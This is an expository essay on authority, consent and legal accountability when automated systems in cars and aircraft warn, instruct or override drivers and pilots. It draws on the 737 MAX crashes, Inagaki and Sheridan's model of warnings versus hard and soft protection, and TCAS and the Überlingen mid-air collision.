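# Accountability and consent when automated systems override or instruct pilots and drivers

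## Authority, responsibility and consent in cockpits and cars

Some aircraft and cars can take control from the person operating them, block what that person does, or issue an order that the person has a duty to obey. In October 2018 the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX that had just left Jakarta kept trying to raise the nose of the aircraft, while an automatic system reacting to a faulty sensor kept pushing the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the sea. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the two accidents together killed 346 people. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, attribute the crashes to sensor faults and to poor design and testing, which left pilots with a system that they did not understand, did not know about and did not manage to stop. (Boeing told airlines about the system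 after the first crash, so the point about knowledge fits the 2018 crew best.)

Most conflicts between a driver or pilot and an automated system are minor. For example, when a driver moves out to pass a cyclist without signalling, the lane-keeping system may pull the steering wheel back towards the middle of the lane. Minor conflicts raise the same questions as fatal ones: whether the person had agreed to the intervention, whether they could end it, and who is accountable for the outcome.

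### Warnings, instructions and overrides

A warning signals danger and leaves the person to choose what to do. For example, when a buzzer sounds because a car has drifted over a lane marking, the driver may steer back, brake or ignore it. An instruction names a specific action, such as a climb, that rules or training oblige the person to carry out. In an override, the machine acts in place of the person or blocks what the person is doing. Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar example on the road. Engineers also speak of a pilot "overriding" the autopilot, but this is the reverse case, and "overruling" is less confusing.

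Whether a message is a warning or an instruction depends on whether the recipient is required to follow it, not on its wording. A dashboard light that flashes "BRAKE" is a warning if the driver remains free to steer round the obstacle. A recorded voice in a cockpit is an instruction if regulators and airlines require pilots to follow it. The difference matters when someone later has to explain what happened. A driver who ignored a warning made a choice, while a pilot who followed an instruction moved the controls herself but acted on the machine's decision. Someone whom the system overrode may have done nothing, or may have been doing the opposite of what the system did.

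A soft protection is an override that gives way if the pilot or driver insists, for example by pushing harder on the control, while a hard protection is one that does not give way as long as it is active. Either kind can produce a false intervention, in which the machine acts even though the situation, or what the person was doing, was safe. A false intervention by a soft protection is mostly a nuisance, provided the person notices in time and knows how to insist. A false intervention by a hard protection can be much worse because the person cannot overrule it.

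### Who decides and who answers

"Responsible" has several meanings in ordinary speech. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper from the American standards body ASTM, separates them. Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions. Responsibility is the duty to complete an assigned task successfully, and it is closely tied to authority. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what a responsible party did. The paper excludes liability, which is the legal consequence of being accountable, such as damages, a fine or a prison sentence.

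Different parties can hold these, as when an autopilot keeps an aircraft at a set altitude. The autopilot has the authority to move the controls and the task of keeping the altitude. If the aircraft strays, the pilot has to explain why, since no one can demand an explanation from an autopilot. If passengers get hurt, the airline or its insurer may have to pay. The pilot can also revoke the autopilot's authority by pressing a button, though ASTM says that this holds "in many cases", not all. Its examples of automation with limited authority include fly-by-wire, in which computers stand between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's moving surfaces, but its examples of authority that the pilot can revoke in flight do not.

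ASTM first considers who should answer for decisions that software makes in place of an airline's own pilots and dispatchers. The candidates are the manufacturer that built the automation and the airline that configured it and flies with it. ASTM holds that only people, or organisations made up of people, can be accountable. It leans towards the airline, which buys, configures and maintains the system, writes the procedures for its use, and already has legal control over starting, conducting and ending each flight. The white paper compares this to maintenance, where an airline that sends its aircraft to an outside workshop is still accountable for whether the work met its requirements.

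The comparison is rather generous to manufacturers. An airline can set the workshop's procedures and inspect the returned engine, but it cannot easily do either with a program whose inner workings only the manufacturer understands. ASTM partly concedes this, since it wants automation that is transparent and configurable enough for the airline to oversee, and it places some of the burden on manufacturers to state the limits of their systems. Where those conditions are not met, the airline has to answer for decisions it has little authority over.

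Today, engineers show that an aircraft's design is safe, and the airline makes its operation safe through procedures and training. If software makes operational decisions, changing a procedure means updating the software, and it is not obvious how an airline would get the manufacturer to do that quickly. It is also unclear how licensing requirements would apply to such software. A commercial airline pilot must have passed an eyesight test within the previous six months, and ASTM asks what the equivalent would be for a system that does not rely on sight.

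### The pilot's final authority

ASTM's remaining problem concerns command and comes from an American regulation that gives the pilot in command authority, responsibility and accountability. Under section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules, in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as ..." the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send a written report of the deviation if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one.

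This is a strong power, but it permits the pilot only to depart from regulations, not to override the flight computer. If a hard protection blocks a manoeuvre, the pilot still has final authority in law, but in practice the software controls what the aircraft does.

The emergency power also belongs to the pilot in command alone, and ASTM points out that even the airline does not have it. Even if automation could one day do everything that the pilot at the controls now does, no one aboard would have the right to break a rule when following it would kill people. As a possible solution, ASTM suggests that the airline could write down in advance what the aircraft will do in particular emergencies, and the regulator could approve those actions as procedures. But a power to deviate is most valuable in emergencies that nobody foresaw, which these procedures would not cover. ASTM leaves open whether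 a pilot could exercise command ahead of time by configuring the system, and whether one person could be in command of several aircraft at once.

### The driver's duty of control

Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, signed in Vienna in 1968, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be physically and mentally fit to drive and must "at all times be able to control" the vehicle. Article 13 adds that drivers must have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can exercise due care and perform any manoeuvre required of them. The United Nations lists 91 parties to the treaty, not including the United States, China or Japan. Norway has entered a reservation to the paragraph of Article 8 that requires drivers to be able to control the vehicle at all times.

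Read literally, those articles hardly allow a car to brake or steer against the driver's wishes. A paper from UNECE (2010), the UN commission whose forum looks after the treaty, concluded that designers of driver assistance systems must let the driver fully control the vehicle. It described several kinds of system that do so. Some only improve a process that the driver has started. Others only inform, as a speed alert does, and the driver decides how to respond. Others intervene in the driving, but the driver can overrule them at any time and may be able to switch them off, as with cruise control.

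A later amendment to the Convention on Road Traffic, Article 8(5bis), covers systems that "influence the way vehicles are driven". Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed the amendment, which is printed in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site. It entered into force on 23 March 2016, according to *Amendments to Articles 8 and 39 of the Convention on Road Traffic* (2014), an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. Under the amendment, a system is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international technical rules on how manufacturers build and fit it and how people use it, or if the driver can overrule it or switch it off. Because either condition is enough, the treaty does not guarantee that drivers can override a system that meets the technical rules. Any such guarantee has to come from the technical rules themselves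 or from national law.

A different provision, the new Article 34bis, covers automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that do all the moment-to-moment work of driving on a sustained basis: steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to events and signalling. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) set out the article, which entered into force on 14 July 2022 according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). The treaty treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using a system that complies with the relevant technical rules and national laws, an approach that a UK government memorandum (2021) calls "deeming". This holds only within the territory of the state whose rules apply, so no country has to accept automated driving because its neighbour does.

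The memorandum attached to the proposal says that this provision does not extend to the assistance systems covered by Article 8(5bis). A driver whose car corrects the steering or brakes for an obstacle therefore still has the ordinary duty of control. When a car is driving itself, Article 34bis makes the journey lawful but leaves national law to decide who is responsible for it. This gap has become more pressing since June 2026, when a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, urges regulators not to let responsibility pass to the user while the system is driving. It also warns that people can mistake advanced hands-free assistance for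 self-driving, although the driver remains responsible for the car.

### Agreeing to an override

How acceptable an override seems depends largely on whether the pilot or driver agreed to be overridden, but section 91.3 and these articles of the Vienna Convention do not address consent.

Explicit consent is a separate act of agreeing, as when a patient signs a form before an operation. Implied consent is agreement that other people infer from conduct. Someone who sits down in a barber's chair has agreed to an ordinary haircut. Similarly, a driver who sets off with automatic braking switched on might count as having agreed to some sudden stops. Advance consent is agreement given beforehand to an intervention the person may not want when it comes. For example, a guest arriving at a party might hand a friend the car keys and ask the friend not to return them later, whatever the guest says then.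 Revocation is the withdrawal of consent. Explicit revocation is withdrawal by a deliberate act, such as telling the barber to stop or pressing an autopilot's disconnect button.

Consent given in advance conflicts with the freedom to revoke it later. A guest might give a friend their car keys before drinking. If the friend returns them on demand, the arrangement is pointless, but refusing becomes dangerous when the guest is sober and needs to drive a child to hospital. Automated systems in vehicles raise the same difficulty when a pilot or driver is incapacitated, meaning physically or mentally unable to perform their duties. An unconscious pilot cannot revoke consent, and a confused one may revoke consent to the system keeping the aircraft in the air.

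A simpler weakness of implied consent is that people may not know what they are supposedly agreeing to. The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash were flying with the automatic system active, but they had never heard of it, so their conduct could not show that they agreed to it. Knowledge is only one of the requirements for valid consent.

### The responsibility gap

Knowledge and control matter to blame as well as to consent. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap", a problem with machines that learn. As Calvert and colleagues summarise his argument, we can hold a person responsible for what a machine did only if they had control of it and knew enough about the machine and their own role. A machine that keeps learning from its surroundings may behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, so no one meets these conditions for some of what it does.

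That argument does not reach very far into today's cockpits and cars, since most of the systems that override people there do not go on learning in service. The automatic system on the 737 MAX did not learn at all. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci widened the problem in 2021 by pointing out that a system can also escape people's understanding because it is opaque, complex or unpredictable. They distinguished four gaps:

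- A **culpability gap** opens when there is no one whom others could legitimately blame for a bad outcome. This is Matthias's original problem.
- A **moral accountability gap** is a loss of people's ability to make sense of their own behaviour and explain it to each other. A driver who cannot say why the car swerved, or whether she or the system turned the wheel, is in this position.
- A **public accountability gap** exists when citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision. An example would be a regulator that approved a system and cannot explain to the families of crash victims how it behaves.
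- An **active responsibility gap** concerns the time before anything goes wrong. The people who design, use or interact with a system may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to see what they owe to others.

John Danaher suggested in 2022 that human responsibility may not be required. Calvert and colleagues reply to this objection that the world does not currently work that way, least of all in traffic. That is a fair description of present practice, but it does not show that Danaher is wrong in principle. A different doubt seems more serious for vehicles. When engineers have chosen every rule that a system follows, and a company has decided what to tell its customers, people other than the driver usually had both knowledge and control. The danger in such cases is less that nobody will be blamed than that the nearest person will be, a pattern for which the researcher Madeleine Clare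 Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone".

The law can assign people responsibility that they cannot exercise. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which people took between two and 26 seconds to take over from an automated vehicle. Suppose a car issues a transition demand, an order to take back control within a set time, and the driver becomes responsible when the time runs out. A driver who needs close to 26 seconds could then be responsible for a car that she is not yet able to drive.

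Calvert and colleagues favour a standard called meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The system must respond to human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anyone. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and that they may have to answer for it. Because that person need not be at the controls, the standard would allow a hard protection that the pilot cannot overrule, provided that the system's behaviour can be traced to such a person, but it offers less guidance on what the pilot is owed.

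Whether an override or instruction was justified, and whether the right people answered for it, depends on facts about the particular system. Four questions bring out the ones that matter:

1. What starts the override or instruction? It may be the person's own request, a sensor reading or a judgement that the person is unfit, and any of the automatic triggers can be wrong.
2. What did the person know, and what had they agreed to? A button pressed on purpose is better evidence of agreement than a setting that was on when the car left the factory.
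3. How can the person end it? An off switch counts for little if the person does not know about it, cannot reach it or has no time to use it.
4. Who had to answer for the result? The person at the controls, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator may each have had some part in the decision, and the one who faces a court or an inquiry is not always the one who had the authority.

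## When it is safer for the machine to act than to warn

An override that nobody asked for needs more justification than a warning, because the machine may have misread the road. Under the principle of human-centred automation, the person always keeps final authority over the machine. But in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory to argue that safety sometimes requires the machine to take authority on its own judgement.

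A machine may need to intervene in two situations. In one, the driver fails to act, as when a distracted driver doesn't brake after the car ahead brakes hard. In the other, the driver does the wrong thing, such as moving into the next lane without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. Automatic braking supplies a missing action that the driver would probably have wanted if she had looked up, but blocking a lane change overrides what she is trying to do. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, sees no serious objection to a machine that acts for someone who cannot, but considers it controversial to give a machine the authority to stop someone.

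### A driver who does not brake

The model assumes a computer that runs two checks. It first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe. If the result is "unsafe", it checks whether the driver is braking, and it steps in only if she seems not to be. Either check can be wrong, so the notation separates the truth from the computer's classification, which goes in quotation marks:

- **U** and **S** mean that the traffic really is unsafe or safe. **"U"** and **"S"** mean that the computer classifies it as unsafe or safe.
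- **A** and **NA** mean that the driver really is taking action or taking no action. **"A"** and **"NA"** are the computer's classifications.
- **P(X|Y)** is the probability of X given Y. For example, P("U"|U) is the share of unsafe situations that the computer recognises, and P("U"|S) is the share of safe ones that it mistakes for unsafe.
- **IA** means that the driver initiates the needed action.

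Suppose the traffic is unsafe and the driver is not braking. A warning prevents the accident only if both checks are right and the driver then responds in time. The probability of that is:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response, so the last factor drops out:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

In a hypothetical example, the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 98% of drivers who are not braking. Automatic braking then prevents the accident with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. If 70% of drivers heed a warning, warnings prevent it with probability 0.931 × 0.7, or about 0.652. In 1,000 such emergencies, automatic braking would prevent about 279 more accidents than warnings would.

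The computer is equally likely to intervene by mistake whether it warns or brakes. When the traffic is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, the probability of a false intervention is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). If the computer mistakes 2% of safe situations for unsafe ones and correctly recognizes 98% of the time that the driver is not braking, the probability is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, or about 20 in every 1,000 such situations. A false warning irritates the driver and may teach her to distrust the system, while false braking may cause the car behind to run into her.

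The computer can reduce these errors by collecting information for longer before it reacts. Delay harms a warning more than an override, because the driver still needs time to understand the warning and respond. An override can therefore wait until the danger is clearer. The formulas leave out this advantage because they give both kinds of help the same detection rates.

### A driver who changes lane at the wrong moment

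For lane changes, the computer runs the checks in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lane, such as frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the next lane is clear. A now stands for the lane change, and **BO** means that the driver breaks it off. When the manoeuvre is unsafe, the probabilities of preventing the accident are:

- **Warning:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
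- **Soft protection:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- **Hard protection:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Here soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, and hard protection temporarily ignores the driver's steering. With the same detection rates as before, hard protection prevents 93.1% of these accidents. Soft protection prevents 74.5% if 80% of drivers give way to it, and a warning prevents 65.2% if 70% respond to it.

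If the lane change is safe, all three interfere with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), but only hard protection forces the driver to give up the manoeuvre. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can easily reduce P("U"|S). Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold suits every driver because drivers disagree about which gaps are safe.

The computer may also predict a lane change when the driver intends none. A silent protection then has an advantage over a warning, because a driver who is not turning the wheel does not notice the protection. But she also gets no chance to learn that the system makes mistakes.

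Hard protection comes first in this ranking almost by definition, because its formula is the same as that for soft protection except that it omits a factor that cannot exceed one. It is harder to determine whether the accidents it prevents outweigh the safe manoeuvres it blocks.

### Weighing a crash against a blocked manoeuvre

Inagaki and Sheridan do not assign a value to either kind of error. The comparison below extends their model and does not come from their paper. It has a precedent in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which gives a rule for choosing between a person and a machine based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how bad each outcome would be.

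Let q be the probability that a lane change the driver starts is unsafe. Let h be the share of unsafe lane changes in which the system steps in, and f the share of safe ones in which it does so wrongly. A share b of drivers give way to soft protection when they should. L is the cost of a crash and C the cost of blocking a safe lane change. Hard protection has the lower expected cost when:

q × h × (1 − b) × L > (1 − q) × f × C

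The left side is the expected loss from crashes in which the system was right and the driver overrode it. The right side is the expected loss from hard protection blocking safe lane changes. With q = 0.01, h = 0.95, f = 0.02 and b = 0.8, the left side is 0.0019 × L and the right side is 0.0198 × C. Hard protection is better if a crash is more than about ten times as bad as a blocked safe lane change.

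On that figure, hard protection seems an easy choice, since a crash is surely more than ten times as bad as a few seconds stuck behind a slow lorry. The result assumes that every unsafe lane change that goes ahead ends in a crash, and that hard protection always works once it has started. It also assumes that drivers do not become more careless under one system than the other, and that soft protection does no harm when it is wrong, because every driver with a clear lane pushes through it.

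The last assumption favors soft protection. If drivers gave way just as often when the system was wrong as when it was right, soft protection would block 80% of the same safe lane changes, and hard protection would be better once L exceeded about twice C. Much of the case for soft protection therefore depends on drivers' ability to tell a correct intervention from a false one.

The cost C is also easy to underestimate. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, describes a petrol tanker that brakes suddenly, too close for the car behind to stop. The driver steers towards the next lane without time to check it. Under hard protection, the steering wheel either locks or turns without changing the car's path, and she may still be turning it harder when she hits the tanker. Soft protection would let her change lanes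 despite the risk. Hard protection would lose its advantage if about one in ten of the lane changes it blocked were an escape like this, and blocking it led to a crash as bad as those the system prevents. The model also has no category for a manoeuvre that is dangerous but better than the alternative.

Inagaki therefore prefers soft protection for lane changes, while accepting that some drivers will override it and crash. The computer cannot determine whether a driver has overlooked the other car, thinks it is far enough away, or has seen it and is escaping something worse. But he accepts hard protection against pressing the wrong pedal in a car park. A driver who hits the accelerator while meaning to brake has made a slip, an action she did not intend, so a machine that stops it does what she was trying to do. This makes her agreement much easier to presume than when a driver makes a mistake,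 such as intentionally changing lane because she wrongly believes it is empty.

### Crashes and acceptance in the simulator

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings, overrides and no help in a driving simulator. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Ten students drove round a simulated motorway at about 80 km/h while answering a simple sum every three seconds, which reduced their attention to the traffic. All drove without help first. Half then drove with warnings and later with overrides, and the other half had overrides first.

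At some points a lane closure forced the driver to pull out while a faster car was in the blind spot. The override there was hard protection, which cancelled the driver's steering. At others a faster car cut in ahead and braked sharply, and the override was automatic braking. Each driver met each danger twice under every condition:

| Help given | Crashes when changing lane | Crashes when a car cut in |
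|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Spoken warning | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Override | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Afterwards the drivers rated each kind of help on a ten-point scale. For the car that cut in, they rated automatic braking about as acceptable as warnings. For the lane change, they rated hard protection about as effective as warnings but significantly less acceptable. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want.

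They also report that hard protection prevented accidents better than warnings did. The lane-change counts do not show this, although Inagaki and Itoh leave out one of their three scenarios, which may have favoured hard protection. With so few crashes, the difference between one and three could easily be due to chance. But Inagaki and Sheridan say the simulated computer made no errors, so under their model hard protection should have prevented every crash.

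Drivers may have disliked being surprised more than being blocked. Inagaki and colleagues found that participants accepted overrides as long as the automation could not surprise them. The comparison between braking and steering cannot show which drivers disliked more, because cancelling a driver's steering both blocks and startles her.

A later experiment, reported in Alzamili (2020), *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, gives some support to the surprise explanation. It gave 24 drivers soft protection and another 24 hard protection. The hard system used sounds to announce when it was taking and returning control, and everyone had practice drives. Drivers accepted hard protection more than soft when the systems could detect the danger, but accepted soft protection more when they could not.

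Alzamili's crash counts also reversed when the systems could not detect the danger. With detectable dangers, drivers had six lane-change crashes in 48 encounters with soft protection and none with hard protection. With undetectable dangers, they ran into the car ahead in nine of 48 encounters with soft protection and 20 of 48 with hard protection. In one of these scenarios, the system blocked a lane change because of a motorbike in the blind spot, and then the car ahead stopped so abruptly that drivers had to steer round it. This resembles the tanker example, though the systems could not detect the danger in half of the experiment's encounters, presumably a far larger share than on a real road.

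### Independent errors and fixed responses

The formulas multiply the two detection rates, which is correct only if the computer's errors about the traffic are independent of its errors about the driver. They may not be independent. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reports that when drivers did mental arithmetic, their gaze often rested on each point for a shorter time in busy traffic and for longer in quiet traffic. A computer that uses eye movements to detect distraction may therefore make more errors in certain kinds of traffic, which may also be the kinds that are hard for it to classify.

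How much the two checks' errors overlap matters little when both checks are accurate. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 98%, the probability that both are right is between 93% and 95%. If each is right only 70% of the time, that probability could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A brake pedal sensor is accurate, but Saito, Itoh and Inagaki's *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop* describes existing drowsiness detectors as tending to be unreliable.

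The evidence gives less support to the model's other simplification, that drivers respond to warnings and soft protection in a fixed way. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared warnings with soft protection, and Itoh gives crash counts from a conference paper of the same title. In one traffic situation, all ten drivers crashed without help, four crashed with a warning and none with soft protection. In another, seven crashed without help, none with a warning and one with soft protection. Itoh suggests that a driver who crashed despite soft protection thought the wheel had stiffened because of a more distant car, not the one in the blind spot.

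Across all four situations in that experiment, soft protection cut crashes from 18 in 40 encounters to two. Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* reports a different simulator experiment, with 27 crashes in 40 encounters without help, ten with soft protection and none with hard protection. Soft protection's reductions in crashes give rough estimates of b, 0.89 in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. In the cost comparison, hard protection would then be better once a crash cost more than about 19 times as much as a blocked lane change using the first estimate, or about six times as much using the second.

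Responses also change with experience. Itoh reports that some drivers who had early alarms stopped judging the danger for themselves and braked when they heard the alarm. When an alarm failed to sound, they braked significantly later. The formulas do not count failures that the assistance itself encourages, because they start from a driver who has already failed to act.

Automatic braking might encourage the same habit. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, argues that drivers are unlikely to rely on it too much, because it works for only a few seconds, which is too short a time to do anything else useful. This seems too optimistic, because a driver who trusts the car to brake can read messages throughout the journey, not just during those few seconds.

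Practice can also make drivers respond better. Muslim and Itoh followed 42 drivers through four weekly sessions with a system that used hard protection for cars in the blind spot and soft protection for other dangers. Crashes fell from 77 in 168 encounters without the system to 26 when drivers first used it. After practical training they fell to eight, and in the last session there were none. Some of the improvement may have come from meeting the same four kinds of danger every week. Inagaki points out that ordinary drivers usually get no further training after they pass their test, so what suits them may not suit airline pilots.

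## Collision warnings that pilots must obey

When two aircraft are about to collide, aviation relies on airline pilots' regular training. The warning system instructs the pilots rather than taking the controls, and they have a legal duty to comply within seconds. If they always did, instructions would prevent as many accidents as an override would, and a pilot could still refuse a wrong instruction.

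The collision warnings come from TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. International rules use the broader name ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft is getting close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off.

### How TCAS chooses a direction

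TCAS works independently of air traffic controllers and their radar:

1. **Tracking.** About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply itself usually contains the altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.
2. **Timing.** The computer estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. If they will pass far enough apart horizontally, it issues no resolution advisory.
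3. **Choosing.** It compares a climb with a descent. According to a presentation by the FAA, it aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet and, if either direction would achieve that, picks the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude.
4. **Coordinating.** If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew gets a climb and the other a descent.
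5. **Instructing.** A recorded voice calls out "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and a green arc on the vertical speed indicator marks the rate to fly.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, specifies the pilot response that TCAS relies on. The pilot should react within 5 seconds to the first advisory and within 2.5 seconds to any later one. In a normal manoeuvre from level flight, the aircraft then takes about three more seconds to reach the usual climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The response to a first advisory therefore takes up to about eight seconds, which is too short for the pilot to discuss it with the controller.

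### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich. One of the two controllers on duty had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated at night for years. The other was working at two screens with a faulty telephone system, and maintenance work had switched off the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict.

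BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before collision | In the Tupolev | In the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the descent begins | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain complies |
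| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS says to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent, which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The aircraft hit each other at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died. The controller never knew that TCAS had contradicted him, because the system did not send its advisories to the ground. After seeing the Tupolev start descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to a third aircraft.

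The Boeing's crew obeyed their warning and still died. When two aircraft's computers coordinate their instructions, each crew's safety depends on the other crew obeying too. A driver who pushes through a stiffened steering wheel also endangers other people, but nobody has told those people to move into her path.

TCAS could reverse an advisory if a crew went the wrong way. To limit how often this happened, its designers set several conditions, including that the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost side by side, and the BFU found that the conditions for a reversal were not met. According to an introductory FAA booklet, a later version, 7.1, improved the reversal logic for cases where two aircraft climb or descend together.

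### What the rules required

The rules in 2002 were unclear about which instruction the Tupolev's crew should follow. ICAO's operating procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. But under training objectives that ICAO had sent to governments in 1997, pilots should follow TCAS if its instructions contradicted a controller's.

The Tupolev's flight manual was also inconsistent. It ranked looking out and obeying controllers as the most important protections against a collision, and it called the response to "climb, climb" a recommendation. But it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The pilots had passed a TCAS course, but they had never practised in a simulator with TCAS, and according to their airline they had never received a real advisory. Unlike the crew of the first 737 MAX to crash, they knew about the automated system on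 their aircraft, but it is hard to argue that they had agreed to follow it over the controller.

BFU named two immediate causes of the accident, the controller's late instruction and the descent against the advisory. It listed the contradictory rules among the systemic causes. Three months after the collision, it had already urged ICAO to require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller said.

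The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to respond to an advisory immediately, "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may refuse only if following the advisory would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. Once the conflict between the aircraft is over, the controller's instructions apply again.

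American guidance from 2001, which BFU reproduces, also lets a crew decline an advisory if they can see the other aircraft well enough to be sure of avoiding it. That can be hard to judge by eye. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing nearly a minute before the collision, but in the dark, with nothing to compare it with, they could not judge its height or path.

### Who answered for the instructions

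The BFU's task was to prevent further accidents, and German law barred it from assigning blame. The courts assigned blame instead, starting with the company that employed the controller.

In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees and acquitted four others. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that three managers received one-year suspended sentences for negligent manslaughter and that the court fined the fourth man, who had been in charge of the maintenance work. According to Swissinfo, the court held that having two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision. Peter Nielsen, the controller who gave the order, was not a defendant. A man whose wife and children died in the Tupolev had killed him in 2004.

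The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct, but the judge said that none of the accused could excuse themselves by pointing to someone else who might have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. By the same reasoning, a company that fails to staff its control room could not excuse itself by arguing that TCAS, or a more obedient crew, should have caught the mistake.

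In July 2006 a court in Constance held Germany liable on different grounds, ruling that the state must compensate Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) explains that securing the airspace was a sovereign task, which Germany had never validly transferred to Skyguide. The first-instance ruling rested on the German constitution, not on any theory about machines. But it suggests that a state can remain liable for instructions it obliges pilots to obey, even when someone else issues them. The airline won even though BFU counted its crew's descent among the causes.

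Spanish courts later gave judgment against the makers of TCAS, although its advisories were correct and the aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed. A maker can be at fault for what happens after a correct instruction, such as a failure to reverse it when one crew disobeys, or for how it explains the instruction. The BFU criticised the manufacturer's pilot guide for describing TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. The guide also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance, unless they invoked emergency authority.

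These cases suggest that a machine's maker can be held responsible even when the machine's instruction was correct, and that a person who gives an order may not be the only one responsible for it. They do not settle who is liable when the machine's instruction is wrong.

### How often pilots obey

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, measured whether pilots obey collision advisories. They used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering 12 months and more than nine million flight hours. From these they took 1,176 first advisories that had lasted at least eight seconds and compared each aircraft's vertical speed with what the advisory required.

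The responses were scored in two ways. Method A was based on industry guidance and measured whether the aircraft had reached the required speed. Method B measured whether the aircraft had done as much as a prompt pilot could have made it do, allowing for a five-second reaction time, a standard acceleration and radar error.

Pilots had correctly followed 37.9% of advisories after eight seconds and 55.1% after 12 under Method A, compared with 55.0% and 53.7% under Method B. Method A's low eight-second figure is therefore partly due to the time an aircraft takes to change direction. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells its pilot to climb. If she reacts after five seconds and pulls up as expected, she will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds. Method B takes this into account, while Method A may count her as having gone the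 wrong way.

The most alarming figure is how often pilots did the opposite of what climb and descend advisories instructed. FlightGlobal, reporting on the analysis, put this at up to 22%, but it was around 5% under Method B. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may overcount these reactions, though they say confirming this would require recordings from the aircraft.

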